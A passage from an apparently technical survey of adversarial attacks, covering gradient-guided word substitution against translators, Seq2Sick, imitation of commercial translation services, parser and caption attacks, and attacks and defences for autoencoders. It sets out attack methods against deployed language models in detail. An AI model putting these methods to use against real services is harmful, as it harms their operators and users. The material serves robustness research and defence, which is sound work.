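Resampling can have a similar effect. Converting 16 kHz audio to the 8 kHz rate of a traditional telephone line removes everything above 4 kHz. Roh and colleagues' latent perturbations have 88% of their energy below that point, so they should lose little. Their waveform perturbations extend further into the high frequencies and should lose more. An attacker can include resampling in the optimisation, as Roh and colleagues do when they convert EnCodec's 24 kHz output to the target model's input rate.

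## Attacks on translation, parsing and captioning

A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so the perturbation budget for text is usually the number of words an attacker may change. Replacing a word may also change the correct output. If an attacker changes "Monday" to "Tuesday" and the translation changes to match, the translation is still correct. An attacker therefore has to search among whole words and show that the new output is wrong for the new input.

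### Choosing a word with the gradient

Translation models represent each word as a vector of numbers, its embedding, and an attacker can compute the gradient of a loss with respect to that vector. The gradient gives an estimate of how much each possible replacement would raise the loss. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, attacked models that translate French, German and Czech into English this way. If $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the embedding of the word at position $i$ and $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ that of a candidate replacement, they look for the position and candidate that maximise

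$$(\hat{\mathbf{w}}-\mathbf{w}_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\mathbf{w}_i}\mathcal{L}.$$

Their loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum of $\log(1-p_t)$ over the words of the correct translation, where $p_t$ is the model's probability for the correct word at position $t$, given the correct words before it. The gradient with respect to that word's raw score has size $p_t$, so the words the model still gets right count most. Cross-entropy instead gives the most weight to outputs the model already gets wrong, which slows PGD down in segmentation.

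A simplified example uses the French sentence "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") and embeddings with only two numbers. The embedding of "Pourquoi" is (0.2, 0.5), and the gradient there is (2, −1).

| Replacement for "Pourquoi" | Embedding | Change | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| construisant ("building") | (1.0, −0.5) | (0.8, −1.0) | 2.6 |
| interrogez ("interrogate") | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, −0.2) | 0.8 |
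| comment ("how") | (0.1, 0.6) | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.3 |

The attacker does the same for "faire" and "cela" with every word in the vocabulary, which takes one matrix multiplication. They then make the replacement with the highest predicted rise. To change another word, they recompute the gradient on the new sentence and repeat.

The numbers in the table are invented, but the unconstrained attack of Michel and colleagues did substitute "construisant" in this sentence, which turned it into nonsense. When they limited the attack to the ten words with the nearest embeddings, it substituted "interrogez". A version that only swapped letters inside a word produced "Puorquoi", which a French reader would still understand.

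The predicted rise comes from a straight-line approximation, which can be inaccurate over a change as large as swapping one word for another. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, therefore used the gradient only to make a shortlist. They ran the 50 most promising words at each position through the model and kept the one with the best actual loss. Testing at least ten candidates was critical for strong results.

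### Seq2Sick

Seq2Sick, the attack that Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Seq2Sick*, adjusts all the embeddings of a sentence together. In a first attempt, they optimised the embeddings freely and replaced each one with the nearest real word at the end. This failed on all 100 texts they tried, because the nearest word was often far away. Seq2Sick instead returns to real words after every step. With $\mathbf{x}_i$ as the original embeddings, $\delta_i$ as the changes and $\mathbb{W}$ as the set of word embeddings, it solves

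$$\min_{\delta}\ L(\mathbf{x}+\delta)+\lambda_1\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2+\lambda_2\sum_i\min_{\mathbf{w}\in\mathbb{W}}\|\mathbf{x}_i+\delta_i-\mathbf{w}\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf{x}_i+\delta_i\in\mathbb{W}.$$

The $\lambda_1$ term, a group lasso, makes most of the changes exactly zero, so only a few words differ from the original. The $\lambda_2$ term steers the search towards real words.

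The loss $L$ depends on the attacker's goal. For a non-overlapping attack, the new output must differ from the old one at every position. If $s_t$ is the original output word at position $t$ and $z_t^{(y)}$ is the model's raw score for word $y$ there, the loss is

$$\sum_t\max\Big\{-\epsilon,\ z_t^{(s_t)}-\max_{y\neq s_t}z_t^{(y)}\Big\}.$$

Each term is the original word's score minus the highest score of any other word. Once another word's score exceeds the original's by $\epsilon$ (here a safety margin, not a perturbation budget), the attack stops optimizing that position.

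For a keyword attack, every word in a set $K$ must appear somewhere in the output:

$$\sum_{k\in K}\ \min_t\ \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\ \max_{y\neq k}z_t^{(y)}-z_t^{(k)}\Big\}.$$

The minimum over $t$ lets each keyword appear at whichever position is easiest. If the score for "police" is below the top word's by 4, 1.5 and 6 at three positions, the attack works on the second. "Arrest" might also have its smallest gap there, so the attack excludes positions where another keyword already has the top score.

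Cheng and colleagues attacked a summariser on news text from the Gigaword dataset and an English-German translator on image captions. The table's share of words changed is their average number of changes divided by the average input length, which was 30.1 words for Gigaword and 11.5 for the captions.

| Goal | Summariser: success | Words changed | Translator: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
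| No overlap | 86.0% | 2.2 (7%) | 89.4% | 3.5 (30%) |
| One keyword | 99.8% | 2.0 (7%) | 100% | 1.8 (16%) |
| Two keywords | 96.5% | 5.0 (16%) | 91.0% | 4.0 (35%) |
| Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.9 (29%) | 69.6% | 5.3 (46%) |

Some of these successes are less impressive than they look. The non-overlap rule compares outputs position by position, so it allows a word from the original output to reappear in a different position. One "completely different" summary of a story about floods still contains the word "river", two places later. The keyword attacks sometimes add words to the input that are close in meaning to the target keywords. To get "police arrest" into a summary about food shortages in North Korea, Seq2Sick changed "korea" to "detectives" and "entering" to "apprehended". The resulting summary, in which "north police arrest" the fourth winter of food shortages, is a fair summary of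 the altered text.

Cheng and colleagues argue that their examples preserve meaning because a sentiment classifier's output changed on only 2.2% of them. But sentences with different meanings can have the same sentiment, so this is weak evidence. They also conclude that these models are more robust than image classifiers, partly because readers can notice even one changed word.

### Harm to the output against change to the input

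Michel and colleagues proposed a criterion that takes changes in meaning into account: an attack succeeds only if it damages the translation more than it damages the source sentence. Let $s_{\text{src}}$ be the similarity between the original and altered source sentences, from 0 to 1. Let $s_{\text{tgt}}$ be the similarity between a translation and a human reference $y$, with $y_M$ as the model's translation before the attack and $\hat y_M$ as its translation afterwards. The relative damage is

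$$d_{\text{tgt}}=\frac{s_{\text{tgt}}(y,y_M)-s_{\text{tgt}}(y,\hat y_M)}{s_{\text{tgt}}(y,y_M)},$$

or zero if the translation has not become worse. An attack succeeds if $s_{\text{src}}+d_{\text{tgt}}>1$. For example, if the source similarity is 0.8 and the translation's score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the sum is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 and the attack counts. If the source similarity is only 0.4, the same damage gives 0.9 and the attack doesn't count.

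They measured similarity with chrF, which compares short sequences of characters. The next table gives their averages, in percent, for a French-English model after three substitutions. The sums are calculated from the first two columns.

| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Damage to translation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 74.3 | 25.6 | 99.9 |
| Ten nearest words | 77.6 | 15.2 | 92.8 |
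| Swapped letters | 86.6 | 23.6 | 110.2 |

The unconstrained attack does the most damage in all 12 combinations of model and language pair that Michel and colleagues tested. But under their criterion, its average exceeds 100 in only one combination, while the letter-swapping attack's average does so in all 12 and the nearest-word attack's in none.

The criterion depends on an accurate similarity measure. ChrF matched human ratings better than two common alternatives, but its correlation with them was only 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English. It also favours swapped letters, which leave most of a word's characters in place. In one example, the attack misspelled two words in a French sentence meaning "It was in July 1969", and the translation changed from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." The translation lost the month, but chrF measured no damage, probably because the reference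 translation also began with "This is".

Adding source similarity to the damage done to the translation can also let an attack pass despite a large change to the input. Seq2Sick's non-overlapping attack produced translator inputs with a similarity of only 0.349 to the originals by BLEU, a measure based on shared word sequences. If BLEU served as the source similarity, the attack would still pass whenever it cut the translation's score by more than 65%. Reporting both numbers, as Michel and colleagues recommend, is more informative.

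### Imitating a commercial translator

Gradient-guided substitution needs the model's weights, which companies keep private. Wallace and colleagues got around this by building copies of Google's, Bing's and Systran's English-German translation services. They sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences and trained a copy on the translations it returned. The copies scored at most 0.5 BLEU points lower than the originals (on a scale of 0 to 100) on a standard news test. The researchers estimated the data for a copy could cost as little as $10.

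They then attacked the copies and tested the resulting examples on the real services. One attack tried to change a word in the translation to its antonym. The attacker could not insert the antonym or its synonyms into the input, which rules out the shortcut that Seq2Sick took with "detectives". Another attack, malicious nonsense, starts from a sentence such as "I will kill you" and garbles it as much as possible without changing the translation. This shows that a model is too insensitive to its input, a fault that Michel and colleagues' criterion does not cover.

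| Service | Antonym: success on copy | Antonym: transfer | Nonsense: success on copy | Nonsense: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 90.5% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 91.0% | 11.0% |

The transfer columns include only examples that had already fooled the copy, so an antonym attack worked on Google for about 19% of all inputs (0.875 × 0.22) and on Bing for about 10%. Imitation helped, since examples made on a model trained on ordinary translation data transferred to Google only 8.8% of the time. In one case, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help made Google output "22°C", a comfortable room temperature.

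Universal phrases, which can be added to any sentence, did more damage. Adding the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times made Systran's translation almost unrelated to its translation of the unaltered sentence, with a BLEU score of 5.46 between the two. Adding seven random tokens instead left the score at about 60. Another phrase made Bing omit the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 test sentences. These results date from April 2020, and Wallace and colleagues reported the flaws to all three companies.

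They also tested a defence in which the service returns slightly different translations, chosen to mislead anyone training a copy. In a simulation with their own translator, the strongest setting reduced the transfer rate of nonsense attacks from 38% to 27%. But the defence also made the service's translations worse, and the service had to generate 100 alternatives for each sentence.

### Parsers and taggers

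A sentence can have many good translations, but a dependency parser has to find one particular structure. It links each word to its "head", the word it depends on, so that in "She reads books" both "she" and "books" depend on "reads". A part-of-speech tagger labels each word with a category such as noun or verb. Replacing one word can change the correct answer for other words. "I am a writer" and "I fire a writer" differ in one word but have different parses, and an attacker who doesn't know the new parse can't compute a loss for the next step.

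One solution is to allow only word replacements that should preserve the sentence's grammatical structure. In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models*, Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2020) took candidates from BERT, a language model that predicts missing words from their context. They required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original, and they did not replace words such as pronouns and conjunctions. They allowed the meaning to change, since words like "cat" and "dog" play the same grammatical role. In a sentence about the relationship between "the futures and stock markets", replacing "stock" with "exchange" caused the parser to make four wrong links between words.

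Their white-box attack uses the margin between the scores of the correct head and the strongest wrong head, summed over all the words. Seq2Sick uses a similar margin for output words. The attack changes the words with the largest gradients first. The table shows the share of words with the correct head when the attacker may replace up to 15% of the words in a sentence. The last column shows the share of sentences in which the white-box attack caused an error.

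| Parser's input | No attack | Black-box | White-box | Sentences with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 95.52% | 88.69% | 80.35% | 77% |
| Words and tags | 95.58% | 89.86% | 83.75% | 69% |
| Characters | 95.73% | 85.89% | 83.25% | 64% |

Three researchers with experience in parsing checked 100 examples from each type of attack. By majority vote, they judged the structure unchanged in 80% of the white-box examples and 75% of the black-box ones. If the sample was representative, counting only attacks that preserve the structure lowers the highest success rate from 77% to about 62%.

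Errors can also spread between separate parts of a sentence, as they do across a segmentation map. Zheng and colleagues changed up to three words in one phrase and counted only errors in another phrase that didn't overlap it. The white-box attack on the word-based parser succeeded for 40% of suitable sentences, and for 29% when at least one word separated the phrases. These attacks could use any word in the vocabulary, so they may have changed the correct structure more often.

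Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, let the structure change and asked other parsers for the new answer. They trained a text generator by reinforcement learning to rewrite whole sentences. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the trees from the target parser and two reference parsers, the main part of the generator's reward is

$$-f(A,B)-f(A,C)+f(B,C),$$

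where $f$ measures how similar two trees are. (The paper calls $f$ a measure of difference, but the signs make sense only for similarity.) The reward is high when the reference parsers agree with each other and disagree with the target. Two further terms reward fluency and closeness in meaning to the original. Once trained, the generator can attack new sentences without any access to the target model.

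The table shows the share of sentences with at least one error, according to the reference models where they agreed and according to people who checked 50 examples. The baseline replaces words in a single gradient step.

| Task and attack | Reference models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing, no attack | 40.7% | – |
| Parsing, baseline | 67.4% | 64% |
| Parsing, generator | 89.0% | 72% |
| Tagging, no attack | 45.7% | – |
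| Tagging, baseline | 71.6% | 16% |
| Tagging, generator | 89.0% | 52% |

The generator scored 89% for parsing, but 40.7% of unaltered sentences already contained an error. For tagging, the results from human judges and reference taggers differ widely. People found errors in fewer of the baseline's attacked sentences than the reference taggers found in unaltered ones, so either one of the measures is unreliable or the 50 sentences were unusual. The generator still scores higher than the baseline on both measures.

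The choice of reference models also matters. When Han and colleagues used two more copies of the target parser as references, the share of words that people judged to have errors fell from 18.3% to 11.4%. Similar parsers tend to make the same mistakes, so comparing their outputs rarely reveals those mistakes.

### Forcing a caption

A captioning model takes an image and writes a sentence, so an attacker can make small changes to the input again. If the change is imperceptible, the correct caption also stays the same. Show-and-Fool, the attack in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), targets Show-and-Tell, which has a convolutional network that turns the image into a feature vector and a recurrent network that writes the caption one word at a time. With pixel values between −1 and 1, the attacker minimises

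$$c\cdot\text{loss}(I+\delta)+\|\delta\|_2^2,$$

where $I$ is the image and $c$ sets the importance of the caption relative to the size of the change.

To force a chosen caption $S_1,S_2,\dots$, the attacker feeds the caption's own words to the recurrent network and requires each next word to win:

$$\sum_t\max\Big\{-\epsilon,\ \max_{k\neq S_t}z_t^{(k)}-z_t^{(S_t)}\Big\}.$$

If each word of the target caption has the highest score given the words before it, a greedy decoder outputs the whole caption. The gradient passes back through the recurrent network and the convolutional network to the pixels, so an attacker can control every word with one small change to the image.

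The keyword version uses the same kind of loss as Seq2Sick, but the attacker doesn't know in advance what sentence will surround the keywords. The attacker therefore starts by feeding the recurrent network the model's original caption, and replaces it every five optimization steps with the model's current caption. With the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", the attack made the model caption a photograph of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee."

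On 1,000 images, Chen and colleagues obtained the exact target caption 95.8% of the time, with an average $L_2$ change of 2.2. Attacks with one to three target keywords succeeded on 96% to 97.5% of images. The target captions were ones the model had generated for other photographs, because a captioner can't produce kinds of sentences that it never learned. The result therefore does not mean that an attacker could force any sentence.

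The finished images also produced captions close to the target on Show-Attend-and-Tell, a related captioner with the same type of convolutional network. The BLEU score for single words was 0.53. The two models' captions for the same unaltered image scored 0.65 against each other, so 0.53 is fairly near the best to be expected. But the images had to be changed by an average of 21.8, about ten times as much as the attack on Show-and-Tell needed.

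Fooling the image classifier inside a captioner is not enough to control the caption. Chen and colleagues ran two standard attacks on the convolutional network alone, and both always changed its label to the chosen one. But the caption contained a word from the new label, or from a broader category such as "food", in only 22.4% of cases with one attack and 34.5% with the other. The captioner uses the network's features, not its label, and an attack can change the label without making the features resemble those of the target object. The attack by Ziv and colleagues on Qwen2-Audio avoided this problem by making the encoder's output match its output for a target recording. Attacks on the image encoders of modern vision-language models can use the same idea.

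## Attacks on autoencoders through the latent code

An autoencoder is meant to reconstruct its input image. An attacker therefore wants an ordinary-looking image that the autoencoder reconstructs as a different one, and can get it by controlling the latent code.

In a variational autoencoder, or VAE, the distribution of codes $q(z\mid x)$ has a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for each entry of the code $z$, which the decoder $g$ turns into a picture. Training maximises

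$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation is high when the decoder can rebuild the input from the code. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and here it keeps the codes close to a fixed prior distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard normal.

### A picture that changes in transit

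Kos and colleagues imagine two people who share a VAE to save bandwidth. The sender encodes a picture and transmits only its code, which the receiver decodes. The attacker cannot interfere with the transmission but has a copy of the VAE. The attacker puts a slightly altered picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender sees a kitten and sends it, but the receiver sees a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account. Stored pictures carry the same risk, for example if a surveillance system compresses its video before analysing it.

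All three of their attacks start from a source picture $x_s$ and look for an adversarial picture $x^*$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\|x_s-x^*\|_2+\mathcal{L}(x^*),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of keeping the change small. Only the loss $\mathcal{L}$ differs.

For the classifier attack, the attacker trains a classifier on latent codes and then makes it output the target class $y_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}}=-\log f_{\text{class}}\big(f_{\text{enc}}(x^*)\big)_{y_t}.$$

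This turns the problem into an ordinary attack on a classifier, for which many methods exist.

The reconstruction attack reuses the VAE's own training loss. The attacker picks a target picture $x_t$, computes its reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$ once, and asks the VAE to produce that instead of its input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x^*)\,\|\,p(z)\big)+H(\hat{x}_t,\hat{x}^*),$$

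where $\hat{x}^*$ is the reconstruction of the adversarial picture and $H$ is the pixel-by-pixel cross-entropy.

The latent attack ignores the decoder and matches the target's code:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}=\big\|f_{\text{enc}}(x_t)-f_{\text{enc}}(x^*)\big\|_2.$$

The attacker can also aim for the average code of many pictures of the target class, which avoids having to find one ideal target.

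### Digits, house numbers and faces

Kos and colleagues tested the attacks on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CelebA (celebrities' faces). Most of the results are for a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained with an extra network that classifies images as real or generated. They scored each attack automatically by encoding the reconstruction again and classifying the new code.

The table shows how often the reconstruction of an adversarial MNIST digit counted as the target digit. Each figure is an average over the nine other digits, calculated from the paper's results for each pair.

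| Attack | Target 0 | Target 4 | Target 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 75% | 0% | 4% |
| Reconstruction, one target picture | 100% | 76% | 97% |
| Latent, one target picture | 100% | 91% | 0% |
| Latent, average code | 99% | 81% | 66% |

The classifier attack made the attached classifier output "4" for every image whose target was 4, but the autoencoder reconstructed none of those images as a 4. Most of the reconstructions looked like a 5, probably because the classifier was confident about latent codes unlike those of real digits.

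The latent attack's failure on 8 probably has a duller cause. When it started from a 0, every reconstruction still counted as a 0, which suggests that the classifier read the randomly chosen target 8 as a 0 too. The average code avoids depending on one picture in this way. (The paper also reports identical success rates for the latent and reconstruction attacks across all 90 pairs of digits, to two decimal places. This looks like a copying error, since another of its tables gives different figures for the reconstruction attack.)

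The next table gives the average $L_2$ size of the change and the time needed to make 1,000 examples.

| Attack | MNIST change | MNIST time | SVHN change | SVHN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 s | 1.77 | 274 s |
| Reconstruction | 3.68 | 734 s | 2.36 | 895 s |
| Latent | 2.96 | 236 s | 2.80 | 242 s |

The reconstruction attack is slow because it runs the decoder at every step. It also mostly failed on SVHN, where about 5 of 100 reconstructions could pass for the target digit 0, compared with about 85 for the latent attack. The comparison is not quite fair, because the latent attack changed the pictures by 19% more. Both attacks used the same $\lambda$, but their losses are on different scales, so it doesn't set the same trade-off for both. Still, the 19% difference seems unlikely to explain such a large gap in success. Kos and colleagues found no setting at which the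 classifier attack worked on SVHN.

Some of the latent attack's successes on SVHN also changed the digit a person would see. In a sample of 12 altered pictures, the autoencoder reconstructed 11 as zeros, but two of the 12 already looked like zeros before reconstruction, and two more were ambiguous.

Faces have no natural classes, so the researchers judged the CelebA results by eye. The reconstruction attack did slightly better on this dataset, with an average change of 8.98 against 9.78 for the latent attack. The paper's summary nevertheless says the latent attack "consistently gives the best results".

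Simpler attacks rarely worked. One FGSM step on the reconstruction loss changed the digit in 0 of 100 pictures for the VAE and 2 of 100 for the VAE-GAN. An untargeted version of the latent attack pushed the code as far as possible from its original value, but it usually failed to produce a reasonable adversarial example because that distance can grow without limit.

### Matching distributions instead of points

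A VAE's encoder outputs a distribution, and the attack of Tabacof and colleagues matches all of it. They minimise the KL divergence between the adversarial picture's distribution, with means $\mu_{a,i}$ and standard deviations $\sigma_{a,i}$, and the target's:

$$\sum_i\left[\log\frac{\sigma_{t,i}}{\sigma_{a,i}}+\frac{\sigma_{a,i}^2+(\mu_{a,i}-\mu_{t,i})^2}{2\sigma_{t,i}^2}-\frac12\right].$$

Suppose the means differ by 0.5 in two entries of the code, and the standard deviations already match. If the standard deviation is 0.1 in one entry and 1 in the other, the two entries add 12.5 and 0.125 to the KL divergence, whereas plain distance would count them equally. The KL divergence thus concentrates the attack on entries that the encoder specifies precisely, which are probably the ones the decoder relies on. Tabacof and colleagues found that the KL divergence worked better than plain distance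 on VAEs.

When Tabacof and colleagues tried to attack the output directly, they only blurred it. Kos and colleagues thought this method sounded like their own reconstruction attack, which they call very successful. But their attack did poorly on SVHN, one of the two datasets that Tabacof and colleagues used, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

Autoencoders proved much harder to attack than classifiers. Changes to the input large enough to fool a classifier barely affected the reconstruction. With larger changes, the reconstruction moved towards the target roughly in proportion to the size of the change, until the input's latent code matched the target's and the reconstruction got no closer.

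Tabacof and colleagues found the same proportionality inside classifiers, where the final conversion to probabilities hides it. If an attack raises the log-odds of a wrong label in equal steps from −4 to 4, the probability goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The label flips in the middle of this range and the attacker can stop there, but a reconstruction has no such threshold.

*Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) measures this trade-off by plotting the output's distance from the target against the size of the change and taking the area under the curve as a score. A score near 100 means that even large changes barely brought the output closer to the target. The paper tests ordinary VAEs and DRAW, a recurrent VAE that can build its image over several steps, using attention to select a patch to work on. The table gives averages over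 MNIST, SVHN and CelebA.

| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, fully connected | 25 | 27 |
| VAE, convolutional | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that DRAW's repeated steps and attention both make it more resistant. The evidence for the steps is weaker than the paper's overall averages suggest, because a real attacker would use whichever attack works better. Without attention, 16-step DRAW scores 75 against the latent attack but only 26 against the output attack, about the same as a plain VAE. With attention it still scores 47, so the full model seems harder to attack. No attack on any model reproduced the target well without visibly distorting the input.

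### How sensitive the encoder is

An attack on the input acts through the encoder, so the size of the change it needs depends on how far the encoder moves the code in response. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) worked out this dependence in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*. They first had to define robustness, because a VAE's output is random and any change to the input changes it at least a little. They call a model $r$-robust to a change in the input if the new reconstruction is more likely than not to lie within a distance $r$ of the original one, which they compute from the mean code.

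They then bound the margin $R$, the size below which every change to the input is harmless in this sense:

$$R\ \ge\ \frac{\min_i\sigma_i(x)\;\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J(x)\|_F}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the reconstruction stays within $r$ when the input is unaltered, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ converts it to a number of standard deviations. $J$ is the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each mean in the code changes with each pixel, and $\|J\|_F$ is its overall size. The bound leaves out small higher-order terms.

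A change $\delta$ moves the mean code by roughly $J\delta$. The decoder already tolerates random shifts of about $\sigma$, so the attack does harm only when its shift is large compared with $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 in every entry, $p$ is 97.5% and $\|J\|_F$ is 0.5, the margin is at least 0.1 × 1.96 / 0.5, or about 0.39. Halving the encoder's sensitivity, $\|J\|_F$, doubles this bound. Doubling $\sigma$ would also double it if $p$ stayed the same, but more noise makes ordinary reconstructions less reliable, which lowers $p$. If $p$ fell to 84%, the bound would be 0.40, which is almost no gain, and at 50% it would be zero.

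The bound assumes that an attack moves only the means, not the standard deviations. To check this, Camuto and colleagues used a "maximum damage" attack, an untargeted attack that pushes the reconstruction as far as possible from the original. Most of the damage came from changes in the means. When they trained models with a constant added to $\sigma$, the measured margins grew, as the bound predicts.

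One weakness of the definition is that it compares the output with the model's own earlier output rather than with the picture. A decoder that returned the same grey square for every code would be $r$-robust for any $r$.

### More regular models

The simplest way to get noisier, less sensitive encoders is to multiply the KL term in the training objective by a number $\beta$ above 1. Researchers introduced this model, the $\beta$-VAE, to make each entry of the code stand for one feature of the picture, a property they call disentanglement. Camuto and colleagues show that the ideal encoder distribution is then

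$$q(z\mid x)\ \propto\ p(z)\,p(x\mid z)^{1/\beta}.$$

A large $\beta$ weakens the picture's influence on the latent distribution, so the distribution widens towards the prior. In experiments, raising $\beta$ increased $\sigma$, shrank the Jacobian and enlarged the margins. But if $\beta$ is too large, the code carries too little information and the reconstructions become poor. Penalising the Jacobian directly also made the models worse at generating pictures.

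*Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) uses a narrower penalty, on the total correlation of the codes:

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big),$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. It is zero when the entries vary independently of each other. The penalty made single-layer VAEs more robust at some cost in sample quality, so the researchers turned to hierarchical VAEs, which have several layers of codes and reconstruct pictures more accurately. Simply adding the penalty to a standard hierarchical model did not bring the same robustness. Their solution, the Seatbelt-VAE, is a hierarchical model with the penalty on its topmost layer of codes. A hierarchy therefore isn't a defence in itself.

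### Guarantees before training

Measured robustness depends on the attack, as the DRAW results show. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021) instead limit the networks' Lipschitz constants. A network has Lipschitz constant $M$ if its output never moves more than $M$ times as far as its input. They limit each layer's constant by keeping its weight matrix close to orthonormal, so that it cannot stretch distances, and then scaling the result to the chosen constant.

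Suppose the decoder has constant $a$, the encoder's mean has constant $b$, and $\sigma$ is fixed. One of their bounds guarantees that two reconstructions, with and without the perturbation, lie within $r$ of each other with probability of at least $\rho$ whenever

$$\|\delta\|_2\ <\ \frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-\rho)\Big(\frac{r}{a}\Big)^2-4\|\sigma\|_2^2}.$$

This holds for every possible input, and the designer can compute it before training begins.

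The guarantee is weak in practice. Barrett and colleagues used $r=8$ and $\rho=0.5$ on MNIST. With $\|\sigma\|_2=0.1$, the formula certifies changes up to 0.22 when both constants are 5, and up to 0.05 when both are 10. The latent attack of Kos and colleagues on a different MNIST model made changes of 2.96 on average, more than 13 times the larger certified change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 8 equals turning 64 of the 784 pixels from black to white, so a reconstruction could change a great deal and still count as robust.

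Setting the constants below about 5 degraded the reconstructions too much, and setting them above about 10 left the models no more robust than ordinary VAEs. Within that range, the constrained models withstood maximum damage attacks better than a standard VAE, by a wider margin than the bound guarantees. The experiments covered only small, fully connected networks.

The encoder's noise enlarges the margin in one bound and shrinks it in the other because the two bounds hold different things fixed. Camuto and colleagues assume that the decoder tolerates the noise at a certain rate, so more noise at the same rate implies a more tolerant decoder. In the bound of Barrett and colleagues, the constant $a$ already fixes the decoder's tolerance, and noise uses up part of it. When they varied the noise in trained models, it mattered much less than the Lipschitz constants.

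### Correcting the code by sampling

A defender can also leave the model as it is and repair the code before decoding it. The encoder only estimates which codes explain a picture. The exact answer, by Bayes' rule, is

$$p(z\mid x^*)\ \propto\ p(z)\,p(x^*\mid z),$$

and the decoder supplies the last factor. If an altered 7 still looks like a 7, a code that decodes to a 0 explains it badly, however confident the encoder is. Suppose the altered picture is at a distance of 3 from a proper reconstruction of the 7 and 10 from the attacker's 0, and the decoder treats pixel errors as normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proper code then has a log likelihood higher by (100 − 9)/2, or 45.5, which is an overwhelming advantage unless the prior strongly favours the other code.

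Markov chain Monte Carlo methods exploit this by starting from the encoder's code and taking random steps that favour codes with higher probability. They need no retraining but require many passes through the decoder, and the chain can get stuck if the codes between the 0 and the 7 explain the picture even worse. In Kos and colleagues' scenario, the sender has to do the sampling because the receiver never sees the picture.

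### Tampering with the code itself

An attacker who can reach the transmission doesn't need an adversarial picture. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, perturb the code $z_0$ on its way to the decoder:

$$\max_{\|z-z_0\|_2\le\epsilon}\ D\big(g(z),g(z_0)\big),$$

where $D$ is the mean squared error between the two pictures. They ran ten steps of PGD on VAEs with codes of 10 entries for MNIST, 30 for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 128 for CelebA. Budgets of up to 1 on the first two datasets and 2 on the third were enough to change the reconstructions markedly. For comparison, two codes drawn at random from a 10-entry standard normal prior are typically about 4.5 apart.

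Some defenses against attacks on the input may make attacks on the latent code easier. Lu and Chen report a potential trade-off between disentanglement and robustness to changes in the code. They also found deterministic autoencoders more robust than VAEs, whereas Tabacof and colleagues had found VAEs slightly more resistant to altered images. These results probably differ because an accurate decoder has to undo what the encoder does. If the encoder divides a number by 10, the decoder must multiply it by 10, so an encoder that shrinks an attacker's changes to the input needs a decoder that magnifies changes to the code.

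The perturbation budget needs a justification, since someone with full control of the channel could replace the whole code. A small budget makes sense for limited interference, such as a weak radio signal. Digital signatures would expose any change to the code in transit, whether small or large, but they don't prevent the attack in which the kitten image is altered before encoding, because the sender would sign the resulting code in good faith.

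### Autoencoders as compressors

Kos and colleagues point to neural image compression as a realistic setting for their attack, but they did not attack an existing compressor, and success on small VAEs may not carry over to one. A VAE trained only on digits tends to turn any input into a digit, which helps an attacker who wants it to output a different digit. A compressor that reproduces every picture faithfully would reproduce an altered picture of a kitten as a kitten, perturbation included. Replacing the whole picture should therefore become harder as the compressor becomes more accurate.

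An attacker might find it easier to increase the size of the file. Learned compressors usually assign short bit strings to likely codes and long ones to unlikely codes, so a perturbation that makes the code less likely should make the file larger, even if the picture is decoded intact. Attackers can also target encoders that aren't used for transmission, such as those that latent diffusion models use to compress pictures before editing them.

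## Attacks on diffusion models and their use to protect images

With a diffusion model, anyone can put a stranger from a photograph into a new scene or imitate an illustrator's style from a handful of pictures. The owner of a picture can hinder this by adding a small adversarial change, called a protective perturbation, before publishing it. This reverses the usual roles, because the owner carries out the attack and the person misusing the picture tries to undo it.

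### How latent diffusion edits a picture

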